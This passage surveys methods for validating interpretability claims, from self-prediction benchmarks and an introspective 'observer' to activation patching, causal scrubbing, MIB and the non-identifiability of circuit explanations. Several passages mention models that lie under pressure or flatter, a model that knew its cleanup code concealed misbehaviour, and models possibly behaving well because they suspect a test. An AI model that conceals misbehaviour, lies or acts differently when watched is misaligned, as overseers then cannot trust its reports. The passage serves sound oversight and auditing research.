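CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour, asking the question as a follow-up to the models' own transcripts. On held-out investigations, including some that used prompts from a different source, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also improved at judging whether a planted hint had changed their answer, although the training contained no planted hints.

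Free-form explanations did less well. The researchers trained the same models to explain their own behavior, then gave these explanations to predictors of varying strength. Weak predictors improved, but strong ones got worse, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

A model that predicts its own behavior well might be reading its internal state, or it might have learned its habits from the training data, as another model could. To tell these apart, researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about one of them, then repeated the experiment with data about the other. Both times, the two models predicted equally well, which is no evidence of *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that only the model has.

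*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion using training data that came partly from the CHIVE pipeline. The paper gave Qwen3.6-27B a separate "observer" role, which shares the model's weights and answers questions about what the assistant did. Across five tests, such as detecting flattery and lies told under pressure, the observer averaged 0.907 AUROC. A more capable outside model reading the transcript averaged 0.828, and activation oracles averaged 0.796. Two larger models trained on the observer's data scored 0.684 and 0.647.

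That gap is large, but some of it may exist because the outsiders learned poorly, since both scored well below the outside reader that had no such training. The tasks also differ, because the observer mostly judged what had already happened, while CHIVE tests predictions of what an edit would change. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside monitor's 0.822. The question of privileged access remains open.

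### Tests in which internal evidence did help

Pando, the benchmark behind the bound on uplift, tests predictions about models trained to follow known rules. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of the small model Gemma-2-2B to make yes/no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten labelled fields. Each copy follows its own randomly chosen decision tree, which uses one to four of the fields. Some copies were trained to explain their rule honestly, some were not trained to explain it, and some were trained to cite a false rule with entirely different fields. A predictor saw ten of a copy's decisions, plus the output of at most one tool, and had to predict its decisions on other inputs. The table shows the predictor's accuracy in per cent.

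| Evidence besides the ten decisions | No explanation trained | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but the predictor votes over decision trees | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

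Relevance patching scores how much each field contributed to the decision, using gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input. It improved predictions in every column compared with a predictor given no extra evidence. With three example decisions instead of ten, its lead was about 10 points when the model's explanation was absent or false. When the explanation was honest, asking the model worked better than any tool.

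The last row shows a stronger baseline, a simple program that samples decision trees consistent with the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It doesn't use the model's internals, but the fact that the rule is a tree is built into it. When the explanations were false, it came within 0.2 points of relevance patching. Much of the measured uplift therefore depends on using a baseline that lacks information about the kind of rule. An auditor of a real model would lack that information too, so the weaker baseline is arguably fairer.

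To explain why the tools differed, Zhong and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores came from whether a field was part of the planted rule. The share was 56% for relevance patching and at most 2% for the SAE methods. Some SAE scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. One SAE method picked its latents by gradient, so a useful signal was lost in the dictionary and its labels. The SAE latents therefore seem poorly suited to this purpose, although the SAEs came from a public release made for the original model and may lack latents for a rule added later.

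CHIVE tested no gradient method, so it is unknown whether one would do better there. Its task also differs from Pando's. Pando's predictor has to find which of ten fields matter, and a score for each field shows this directly. CHIVE's predictor already has a named edit and the full conversation, and must judge whether the edit causes a change in the conversation.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) used mechanisms identified by earlier research to predict whether a model would answer altered inputs correctly. For five tasks, they located the internal variables on which correct answers depend. Their best method copies the variable's value from the run on a new input into runs on familiar inputs and checks whether the expected answer follows. On Wang and colleagues' name task, with the names switched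 to another language, it scored 0.997 AUROC, against 0.767 for the best confidence score. Averaged over tasks, it beat earlier methods by about 14%.

This is a weaker kind of prediction than CHIVE requires, because the model has already processed the new input and the method predicts only whether its answer is correct. Some representations in early layers did well on intervention tests but predicted correctness poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that researchers choosing between two units with similar intervention scores might prefer the one that predicts correctness better.

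The other positive results come from models with hidden knowledge or behavior. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes oracles recovering the secret word from a model trained to give hints about it without saying it. On an auditing benchmark reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread, agents with NLAs outperformed baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. Karvonen and colleagues think such tests are easier because narrow fine-tuning leaves something out of place in the activations. For the secret word, a good strategy is to list the concepts active as the model's turn begins and flag any that the conversation never mentions. A natural mistake such as Gemma's leaves no such sign, because its cause is in the prompt.

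### Why not just run the model?

Running a model on an input shows exactly what it does, so there is no need to predict it. Thirty samples before and after an edit answer a CHIVE question better than any agent with any tool. Karvonen and colleagues accept this and say that doing well on their test isn't useful in itself. They defend the test as a proxy, arguing that interpretability tools matter most where their answers can't be checked any other way, so researchers should first find out how often the tools are right on similar questions with known answers.

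The strength of that defence depends on whether such questions exist outside the test. Rare events are the clearest example. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 answers, 30 samples have about a 0.03% chance of showing it, and a tester would need roughly 300,000 for a 95% chance. A service producing ten million answers a day would see it about 100 times. Testers could use an explanation that identified the trigger to choose which inputs to try, and *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes predicting problems before they arise among the main uses of interpretability. CHIVE provides no evidence either way, because it drops behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of answers. The section on deriving accuracy from structure discusses whether an explanation can beat sampling with the same amount of compute.

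Sampling also requires an input, and an auditor can't produce some inputs, such as a prompt containing a password they don't know. To learn whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, they would need a prompt that differs from real use only in being a test, which is hard to build. Pando gives this reply some support, since internal evidence helped most when the predictor had the fewest examples. But the inputs were still ordinary ones that anyone could have written.

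Other questions concern internal states that a model's output may never show. For example, Anthropic's published assessments of its models include the claim that a model knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehaviour. Two models could give the same answers to every prompt tried and still differ in what they knew. Karvonen and colleagues agree that evidence about such states can be valuable, but note that claims about them often imply a prediction about behaviour. For example, evidence that a model viewed a permissions bypass as legitimate is reassuring only if the model would otherwise have held back. They recommend testing such predictions directly where possible, by changing the prompt or the activations.

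## Intervening on the claimed mechanism

Two networks can give the same output on every prompt but compute it in different ways. A researcher can't distinguish them by editing prompts, so they have to change something inside the networks. The basic technique is *activation patching*. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value it takes on another input, lets the rest of the computation run, and looks at the output. Wang and colleagues tested the Name Mover heads this way.

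The second input matters as much as the part being patched. If a researcher patches from a sentence in which a random name replaces "Mary", the experiment measures how the model prefers the right name to a random one, not how it chooses between "Mary" and "John". In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) favour patching with values from real inputs over zeros or noise, because the part then takes only values that the network produces. They also note that exact patching becomes impractical in large models, since it needs a separate run for every connection tested. Gradient methods estimate all the effects in a fixed number of runs but are less accurate.

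### Predicting the result of a swap

Activation patching shows that a part of a network affects the output, but not what that part computes. In an *interchange intervention*, we use a hypothesised algorithm to predict a patch's result in advance. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds two of them to get $S_1$, keeps the third as $w$, and then adds $S_1$ and $w$. The claim to test is that a hidden neuron, $L_3$, holds $S_1$.

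On the input $[1,3,5]$, the algorithm has $S_1 = 4$ and outputs 9. On $[4,5,6]$, it has $S_1 = 9$ and outputs 15. Using $S_1 = 9$ in the first calculation gives $9 + 5 = 14$. If the claim is right, copying $L_3$ from the network's run on $[4,5,6]$ into its run on $[1,3,5]$ should also make it output 14.

Suppose two candidate networks each output $L_1 + L_3$. In network P, $L_3$ is the sum of the first two inputs and $L_1$ is the third. In network Q, $L_3$ is the sum of the last two and $L_1$ is the first. Both networks add correctly, so testing their outputs alone can't tell them apart. After the swap, P outputs $9+5=14$, but Q outputs $11+1=12$. The claim about $L_3$ is therefore true of P and false of Q.

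One swap can also miss the error. If the second input is $[2,4,6]$, the algorithm predicts $6+5=11$. Q outputs $10+1=11$, so it passes. Researchers therefore use many pairs of inputs and report the share on which network and algorithm agree, called *interchange intervention accuracy*:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[\,H_{X \leftarrow X(c)}(b) \;=\; N_{\Pi \leftarrow \Pi(c)}(b)\,\Big].$$

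Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $b$ is the input being run and $c$ is the input that supplies the new value. The algorithm is $H$, and $X$ is one of its variables. The network is $N$, and $\Pi$ is the part of it that supposedly holds $X$. The bracket is 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. On the two swaps above, P scores 100% and Q scores 50%.

$\Pi$ can be something other than a neuron, such as a direction or an SAE latent. A researcher can re-express an activation in these coordinates, swap some of their values, and convert back. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops the theory behind the test, in which a good algorithm faithfully simplifies the network's low-level details.

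The adding network has only three hidden neurons to search, but in a large model any group of parts, or any part of a part, could hold the variable. Stanford AI Lab calls the number of possible matches "astronomically large" and narrows it down with methods that need less computation. A failed swap rules out only one location for $S_1$, so the network might still compute $S_1$ somewhere else.

### Causal scrubbing

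An interchange intervention tests a part of the network that is claimed to be important. Such a claim also implies that everything else doesn't matter, and *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tests for both importance and unimportance at once. Redwood wanted a test that follows mechanically from the hypothesis, so that a researcher's judgement about each result would matter less.

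The hypothesis has three components: a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that gives the interpretation, and a map from each node of the small graph to a node of the large one. Suppose a network reads three numbers and outputs true or false. The interpretation is that part A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B checks the second in the same way, and part D outputs true if either check succeeds. According to this hypothesis, the third number and another part, C, are irrelevant. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

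1. Draw an input from the data, such as $(5,6,7)$. The interpretation gives "true" at D.
2. Draw another input on which D should also be true, such as $(8,0,4)$. D's activation will stand in for its activation on this input.
3. Build that activation from further inputs. On $(8,0,4)$, A is true and B is false, so take A's activation from an input whose first number exceeds 3, such as $(9,1,2)$, and B's from one whose second number doesn't, such as $(1,2,9)$. Take C's from any input at all.
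4. Continue in this way back to the network's inputs. For example, A gets its first number from one input and the irrelevant numbers from another.
5. Compute the output from this patchwork, measure the loss (the network's error), and average over many draws.

If the hypothesis is true, none of these replacements should matter much. Redwood measures the share of performance that survives:

$$\text{performance recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

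where $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original network's loss and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the correct answers are randomly reassigned.

Redwood draws replacement activations from other inputs because a part can be irrelevant to a task while the rest of the network still relies on its outputs having a typical size and spread. Setting the part to zero, or to its average, tests whether the network could do without it, which is a stronger claim than researchers usually mean when they say a part "doesn't matter". The unusual values can also help or harm performance unpredictably.

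### What scrubbing rejects and what it lets through

Redwood first tried the method on a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first of the hypothesis's three claims was that three attention heads carry the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The second and third claims described where those heads get their information. Scrubbing recovered 88% of performance with the first and second claims, 84% with the first and third, and 72% with all three. Redwood concluded that the account was subtly wrong, because it either missed pathways or misdescribed the features.

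The method's clearest success was in testing a widely accepted account of *induction*, in which a model predicts B after A when "A B" appeared earlier in the text. In a two-layer model without MLPs, the simple account recovered only 35%. Redwood then revised the account to let the relevant heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and receive information from the first layer by more routes, and to treat three first-layer heads separately. The revised account recovered 86%. Checking only that the heads matter would have given no reason to make these changes.

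These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a more specific hypothesis permits more replacements and so gets a harder test. The test of the full account of the parenthesis network mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. A vague hypothesis permits few replacements and can score close to 100% while explaining very little.

Some false hypotheses also get good scores. If two features always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other, because both labels permit the same replacements. The effects of omitted parts can also cancel out. Suppose a model prefers the right answer by 3 points. The heads in the hypothesis contribute 3, and the hypothesis omits a part that adds 1 and some suppressing heads that subtract 1. If replacing the activations of both omitted parts removes their effects, the model still prefers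 the right answer by 3, so the hypothesis scores well despite the omissions. Redwood cites the heads that work against the Name Movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit as a real example of such suppression.

A third failure occurs when scrubbing reduces noise that was hurting the model, which makes a hypothesis that overlooks correlations in the noise appear more accurate than it is. For example, if two noisy terms always rise and fall together and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. Scrubbing that draws them from unrelated inputs cuts the variance of the sum to 2. Redwood thinks an adversarial process could fix many of these problems, with an opponent adding detail to the hypothesis wherever that changes the score most.

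The data also impose practical limits. Replacement inputs must match exactly on the relevant value, which rules out most tests of continuous quantities, and a long text may have no match at all.

Few researchers adopted the method. Buck Shlegeris, one of its inventors, later wrote in the comments on Redwood's post that it was still the most reasonable measure of how much an explanation explains. But he thought its main result was negative, because it showed that explanations of realistic models were poor. Redwood stopped its interpretability work a few months later. He suspects that others avoided scrubbing partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked fairly well on very small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up. Shlegeris now recommends judging interpretability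 by how much it helps with practical tasks, which is close to the reasoning behind uplift.

### Checking the steps in between

Scrubbing and interchange interventions both judge a claim by the final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that this leaves the intermediate steps unchecked. They treat a network $t$ as a sequence of $n$ steps and its explanation $h$ as a readable program with the same number of steps. A function $\alpha_i$ translates the network's activations after step $i$ into the program's symbols, and $\gamma_i$ translates symbols back into activations. Writing $t_{1..i}$ for the first $i$ steps, they require two things for every $i$:

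$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(t_{1..i}(x)) = h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

$$\Pr_x\big[t(x) = t_{i+1..n}(\gamma_i(h_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))))\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The first condition requires the program and the network to hold the same information after $i$ steps. The second requires that replacing the network's first $i$ steps with the program's rarely changes the answer. Two more conditions make the same comparisons one step at a time, starting step $i$ of the program from the network's own state after step $i-1$.

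Testing each step separately isn't enough, because small errors accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 2% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on up to 40%. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the best-known explanation of a network trained on modular addition came with evidence for single steps but not for sequences of steps. To check the conditions, a researcher only has to count the test inputs on which each equation fails, and standard statistics then give a confidence interval for $\varepsilon$.

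Their new case study is *2-SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a set of two-part conditions can all hold at once. For example, "$x_0$ or $x_1$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" both hold if $x_0$ is true and $x_1$ is false. They generated a million solvable and a million unsolvable formulas, each with ten conditions and at most five variables, and trained a two-layer transformer that was right on 99.76% of the test formulas. By their account, the first layer converts the text into a list of conditions, and the second tries the possible assignments of true and false, of which there are at most 32. They inferred the first layer's role from its attention patterns, but had to fit decision trees to the network's behaviour to explain the second. They report that this explanation and the one for modular addition both satisfy their conditions for explanations.

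This is stronger evidence than matching outputs, but it depends more on the choices of the claimant, who has to divide the network into steps, usually by layer, and design a translation for each. Palumbo and colleagues compare $\alpha$ to a probe, a small model trained to read a property from activations. A flexible enough $\alpha$ could compute the property itself, and the first condition would then hold even if the network never used that property. The second condition partly guards against this, because the rest of the network has to work with what the program supplies. Palumbo and colleagues consider their conditions necessary for a valid explanation but perhaps not sufficient.

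### Unit tests for specificity

An intervention can have exactly the predicted effect because it disrupts much of the network, including the target. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in seven models. They found that circuits for different examples of a task share many components, and that the model needs these shared components to do the task. They measured separately whether the components are specific to the task, since a component that every task needs would also pass a test of necessity.

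*When Circuits Are Too Broad* (2026) turns this concern into a set of negative controls, which it calls mechanistic unit tests. Suppose a researcher claims that certain heads make a model classify film reviews as negative, and shows that disabling them makes negative verdicts rarer. The protocol asks for four further results:

- The effect survives *nuisance rewrites*, which change the wording but not the meaning. Disabling the heads should work as well on "What a dreadful film" as on "The film was dreadful".
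- The mechanism fails on *matched negatives*, which look similar but lack the property. If the heads respond in the same way to "not dreadful at all", they probably detect the word "dreadful".
- There is little *off-target damage*. The model should still write grammatical sentences and answer unrelated questions.
- The claimed mechanism beats *cheap baselines with the same budget*. If 10 heads chosen at random have as much effect as the 10 in the claim, the claim has found nothing special.

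Researchers can make almost any intervention look effective, or harmless, by choosing its strength. The protocol therefore plots the effect on the target against off-target damage across a range of strengths, which gives a *specificity frontier*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that weakening the claimed heads by half halves the negative verdicts and lowers performance on other tasks by 5%. If weakening a random set of heads enough to get the same effect lowers performance by 20%, the claim is at least partly specific. If it also lowers performance by 5%, the claimed heads have no advantage, however large their effect on reviews.

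The evidence for the protocol is still limited to one controlled case study and a small pilot on distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2, in which evidence from the target alone hid failures on wording and negation. Earlier, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits to check whether each preserved the behaviour, localised it and contained nothing superfluous. Circuits that researchers had built into a model met these criteria, while circuits found in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

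### MIB: the same swaps for every kind of unit

In the tests so far, the claimant chooses the units. Mueller and colleagues instead fixed the algorithm and the swaps, and compared how well different kinds of unit capture the algorithm's variables. Their benchmark uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, on tasks that include Wang and colleagues' name sentences, two-digit arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each input comes with a fixed set of other inputs to use for patching, and part of the test data is private. One track ranks methods for finding circuits by how well the model performs using only the circuit. The other ranks methods for finding variables, mostly by interchange intervention accuracy.

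For addition, the proposed variable is the carry. Suppose the algorithm computes $17+25$ but uses the carry from $30+47$, which is zero. It then gives 32 instead of 42. If the chosen part of the model holds the carry, replacing that part's activations with those from $30+47$ should make the model answer 32 too.

Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing that part:

- *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) starts with random perpendicular directions in an activation and trains them to maximise interchange accuracy.
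- Three methods start from existing coordinates: the raw entries of the activation, its principal components (the directions of greatest variation), or the latents of publicly released SAEs. Training then selects which coordinates to swap.
- The crudest method swaps the whole activation.

The table gives Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy in per cent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first two columns come from a set of school science questions.

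| Units swapped | Chosen answer | Position of the answer | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 88 (99) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) |
| Raw entries | 85 (100) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 84 (100) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) |
| SAE latents | 74 (94) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 68 (100) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) |

DAS did best on average in every column. It has an advantage, because it is the only method that builds its units using the algorithm it is trying to match. The comparison between SAE latents and raw entries is fairer, since the same training selects from both. In the final version of *MIB*, there are ten such comparisons across the science questions, a simpler multiple-choice task and addition. Averaged over layers, SAE latents were worse in nine and tied in one. (*MIB* calls the raw entries "neurons", but most of them are entries in the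 residual stream, not neurons inside an MLP.)

This is direct evidence against the hope that SAEs recover the variables a model computes with. It covers only variables that researchers had already named, and only two public families of SAEs, so other dictionaries might do better. The benchmark also doesn't test whether SAEs can suggest variables that nobody has thought of, so they may still be useful for that.

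The bottom row shows that a high score can mislead. Swapping the whole activation at some layer transferred the chosen answer every time, because the entire state at that point contains whatever the model is about to output. The 100% score therefore doesn't show how the model represents the answer. Pairs that change both the answer's position and its letter help expose this problem, because swapping the whole activation can't transfer one variable without the other.

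Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report the results of a public competition based on the benchmark, held later in 2025. One team improved on DAS by adding nonlinear functions during training. On a task about facts about cities, the average accuracy in locating a city's country in Llama rose from 58% to 70%, and in locating its continent from 75% to 84%. Accuracy on the carry didn't improve (53% against 54%). For the smaller Gemma-2 model the baseline is itself uncertain, since *MIB* reports 56% for DAS on the carry and Arad and colleagues report 31%.

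The gains for cities may not mean that the new method found better units. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough search can locate almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't have, and ask for controls that would rule this out. The search is optimized for the same kind of score used to evaluate it, so a stronger search can raise the score without making the claim any truer. Several incompatible explanations can also pass the same test, as the next section discusses.

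### Where the units still matter

Interventions are good at detecting false labels, such as the claim about network Q, but omissions are harder to detect. A true claim about one variable passes an interchange intervention on that variable, whatever the claim leaves out. Scrubbing and replacing whole sequences of steps do test the rest of the network, but they can miss omitted parts whose effects cancel out. Needless complication goes undetected, as it did in the two-neuron network, because the formula for interchange accuracy doesn't include the number of coordinates swapped.

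As in the two-neuron network, the claimant's units affect only the choice of swaps, but that choice changes what a pass or a failure means. *MIB* leaves open at least two explanations for the poor scores on the carry. The models may not compute a carry at all, or they may represent it in a nonlinear form that the baseline units can't capture. Testing the wrong units can therefore make a true claim about the algorithm look false. Units that are too large can make a false claim look true, as the whole-activation result showed.

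An automated system could run these tests quickly, since each swap takes only a few runs of the model and scrubbing derives its replacements from the hypothesis. The main obstacle is stating the claim to test. A label describes only when a latent fires, so an agent would first have to state what the latent does to the output, and on which inputs. Letting the same agent choose the test pairs would also be risky, because an agent that tested network Q only with pairs like $[1,3,5]$ and $[2,4,6]$ would report 100% accuracy for a false claim.

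## Why incompatible explanations can pass the same intervention test

An agent that tested network Q on badly chosen pairs of inputs would accept a false claim that better pairs would expose. But two contradictory explanations can both pass on every pair. Statisticians call a model *identifiable* when the data and the modelling assumptions allow only one set of parameter values. By analogy, an explanation of a network is identifiable if no rival explanation meets the same standards.

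In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether only one explanation of a behaviour meets the usual standards. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour at the same level of simplification but give different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

### Listing the explanations of a very small network

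They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could search the candidate explanations exhaustively. They followed both of the routes that researchers take with larger models:

- *Circuit first.* They listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output, deleted everything outside it, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. For each one, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate that fitted the activations.
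- *Algorithm first.* They wrote XOR as a formula with intermediate results, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both". They tried storing each intermediate result in every possible group of neurons, and kept the placements with perfect interchange accuracy.

The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with about 536 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found perfect placements for both, 159 in total.

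A second XOR network helps explain the large number of readings. One of its circuits had 24 readings. In half of them, one neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1), and in the other half the same neuron computes NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). The neuron's activation is at one end of its range when both inputs are 0, at the other end when both are 1, and in between when they differ. The neuron computes NAND if the threshold separating activations read as 0 from those read as 1 is on one side of the middle values, and NOR if it is on the other side. The network itself applies no such threshold, because the neuron passes on its activation as a number.

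Interventions left far fewer candidates. Of 56 possible XOR formulas, four fitted this second network, in 12 placements overall, compared with 114,230 readings from the circuit-first search. The comparison is rough because the two searches allow different gates. The 12 placements also conflict less than their number suggests. All of them put AND, or its negation, in the same neuron of the first hidden layer, and two of the four formulas are the same calculation with true and false swapped. But the placements differ on which of the other two neurons in that layer holds OR, and on whether the second layer holds a further step.

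Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 perfect circuits.

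These are still toy networks, and nobody can list all the explanations of a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at scale, but argue that anyone who expects this has to show why.

### Why an unrestricted map fits almost any algorithm

Méloux and colleagues assigned each intermediate result to whole neurons. Tests on large models usually re-express the activations in new coordinates first. Distributed alignment search, for example, rotates them. The theory behind these tests allows any reversible map, not just rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without a limit on the map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that solves the task.

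For example, network Q outputs $L_1 + L_3$, where $L_1$ is the first input and $L_3$ is the sum of the other two. The false claim is that part of its hidden layer holds $S_1$, the sum of the first two inputs. The pair $(L_1, L_3)$ is $(1,8)$ on $[1,3,5]$ and $(4,11)$ on $[4,5,6]$.

1. The two states differ, so each one identifies its input. Anyone who knows the state can therefore look up everything an algorithm would compute from that input, including $S_1$.
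2. Define a map that replaces each state with two copies of a tag, so that $(1,8)$ becomes $(1,1)$ and $(4,11)$ becomes $(2,2)$. Either tag alone now identifies the input. Declare that the first tag holds $S_1$, with tag 1 meaning 4 and tag 2 meaning 9.
3. Run the network on $[1,3,5]$ and swap in the first tag from $[4,5,6]$. The result is $(2,1)$. No input produces this pair, so the map is still free to translate it back into any unused state.
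4. The algorithm predicts $9+5=14$ after this swap. Choose a state on which Q outputs 14, such as $(7,7)$, and let $(2,1)$ stand for it. The opposite swap gives $(1,2)$, for which the algorithm predicts $4+6=10$, so let it stand for $(5,5)$.

Q now scores 100% on a false claim because the map's builder worked out the answers beforehand and stored them in it. With only these two inputs, a suitable rotation would also pass. Once $[2,4,6]$ is added, no rotation passes, since a rotation of two neurons has only one adjustable angle, but the map of tags can still pass with more entries.

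The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer and makes five assumptions:

- There are at most as many inputs as whole numbers, which is true of text. This leaves unused states for step 4.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
- From every layer, some state leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm, with one to spare in each layer.
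- The network already solves the task, so it gives the right answer when there is no swap.

Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the second condition, if rounding is ignored.

### What happened on untrained models

The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone can find it. To see whether training would find one, Sutter and colleagues tried reversible neural networks as maps on Pythia, a family of open language models, using Wang and colleagues' name task. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second, and the algorithm output the other name.

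The maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task, at all four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover these models because it assumes the network solves the task. They could still pass because the test measures accuracy on runs with a swap, which let the map supply the answer.

In a small network that compares two pairs of items and gives one of two answers, flexible maps scored over 80% before the network had any training. Linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are harder to find there. But this difference disappeared with flexible maps, which were nearly perfect in every layer.

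Some algorithms still failed in practice. One that only stores the first item stayed near 50% with every kind of map. When Sutter and colleagues cut the map's training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted more than 99% of them, which suggests that a map of limited size can memorise a small set but not a large one.

### Ways to exclude the rivals

One remedy is to restrict the maps, for example to linear ones. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear maps approached perfect accuracy only after full training, and their scores roughly followed the model's own progress on the task, so the restriction does separate trained from untrained models here. But it assumes the network stores the variable linearly, and other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers in a helix. Taking the success of linear maps as proof of linear storage would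 also be circular. Sutter and colleagues find the pattern suggestive but can't formally justify that intuition, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself. Even a tight restriction doesn't guarantee a single answer, since Méloux and colleagues allowed only whole neurons and still found many placements.

Testing on new kinds of input works better. Sutter and colleagues first scored their maps on unseen sentences, but the names in those sentences also appeared in the training set. When they used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find a good map for the untrained 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the flexible map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. This is one task and one model size, but the change exposed a fault that did not show up in tests on ordinary held-out data. But new inputs can't distinguish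 between two explanations that both generalise. XOR has only four inputs, so no new input could separate the 12 placements.

Another response is to accept several explanations. Classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different quantities and make the same predictions, and physicists use both. Someone who only wants to predict a network's behaviour could likewise accept more than one explanation. An auditor who plans to monitor or disable a particular neuron can't, because they need to know which neuron holds the variable. Explanations at different levels of detail also needn't conflict, but Méloux and colleagues kept the level of detail fixed, so this doesn't reconcile the rival explanations they found.

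Changing the level of description may still help researchers find claims that hold up. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that a circuit's algorithm stays fairly constant across training and model size, while the components that implement it change. Separately trained SAEs can find different latents that span much the same subspace. In the XOR example, the same neuron holds AND in all 12 placements, so a researcher could report that and leave the location of OR open.

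Preferring the shortest explanation (defined precisely in a later section) rules out some rivals but not all. Two of the four XOR formulas need fewer intermediate results than the others, which cuts the 12 placements to four. Those four are equally short but still give conflicting accounts of OR. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that an explanation should be dismissed for having one more component than a quite different rival.

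The complexity of the simplest map that works is a more useful measure than a single score. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect both before Pythia was trained and throughout its training, while maps of one or two layers became perfect only later. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity a gain in accuracy is worth, and note that an earlier debate about probes never settled the same question.

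### Which claims an intervention supports

Passing an intervention test supports a narrower claim than researchers often make. Joshi and colleagues sort claims into three levels from the study of causation (association, intervention and counterfactual), using a model that refuses harmful requests as an example.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusal | Refusal can be read from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
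| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Changing this layer affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new attacks |
| On one prompt where the model complied, a specific change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked on that run | Whether it would work on other prompts |

Evidence at one level doesn't justify claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. They also ask researchers to state the *equivalence class*, meaning all hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. Their example is a pair of iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A claim is identifiable if every hypothesis in the class agrees on it. An interchange test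 therefore supports the claim that the network responds to these swaps, through this map, as the algorithm predicts, but not the claim that the network uses this algorithm and no other.

Hu and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowing that a part matters and knowing what it does. Temporarily silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits downstream. Removing an attention head from a language model can be misleading in a similar way, because later components partly compensate for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

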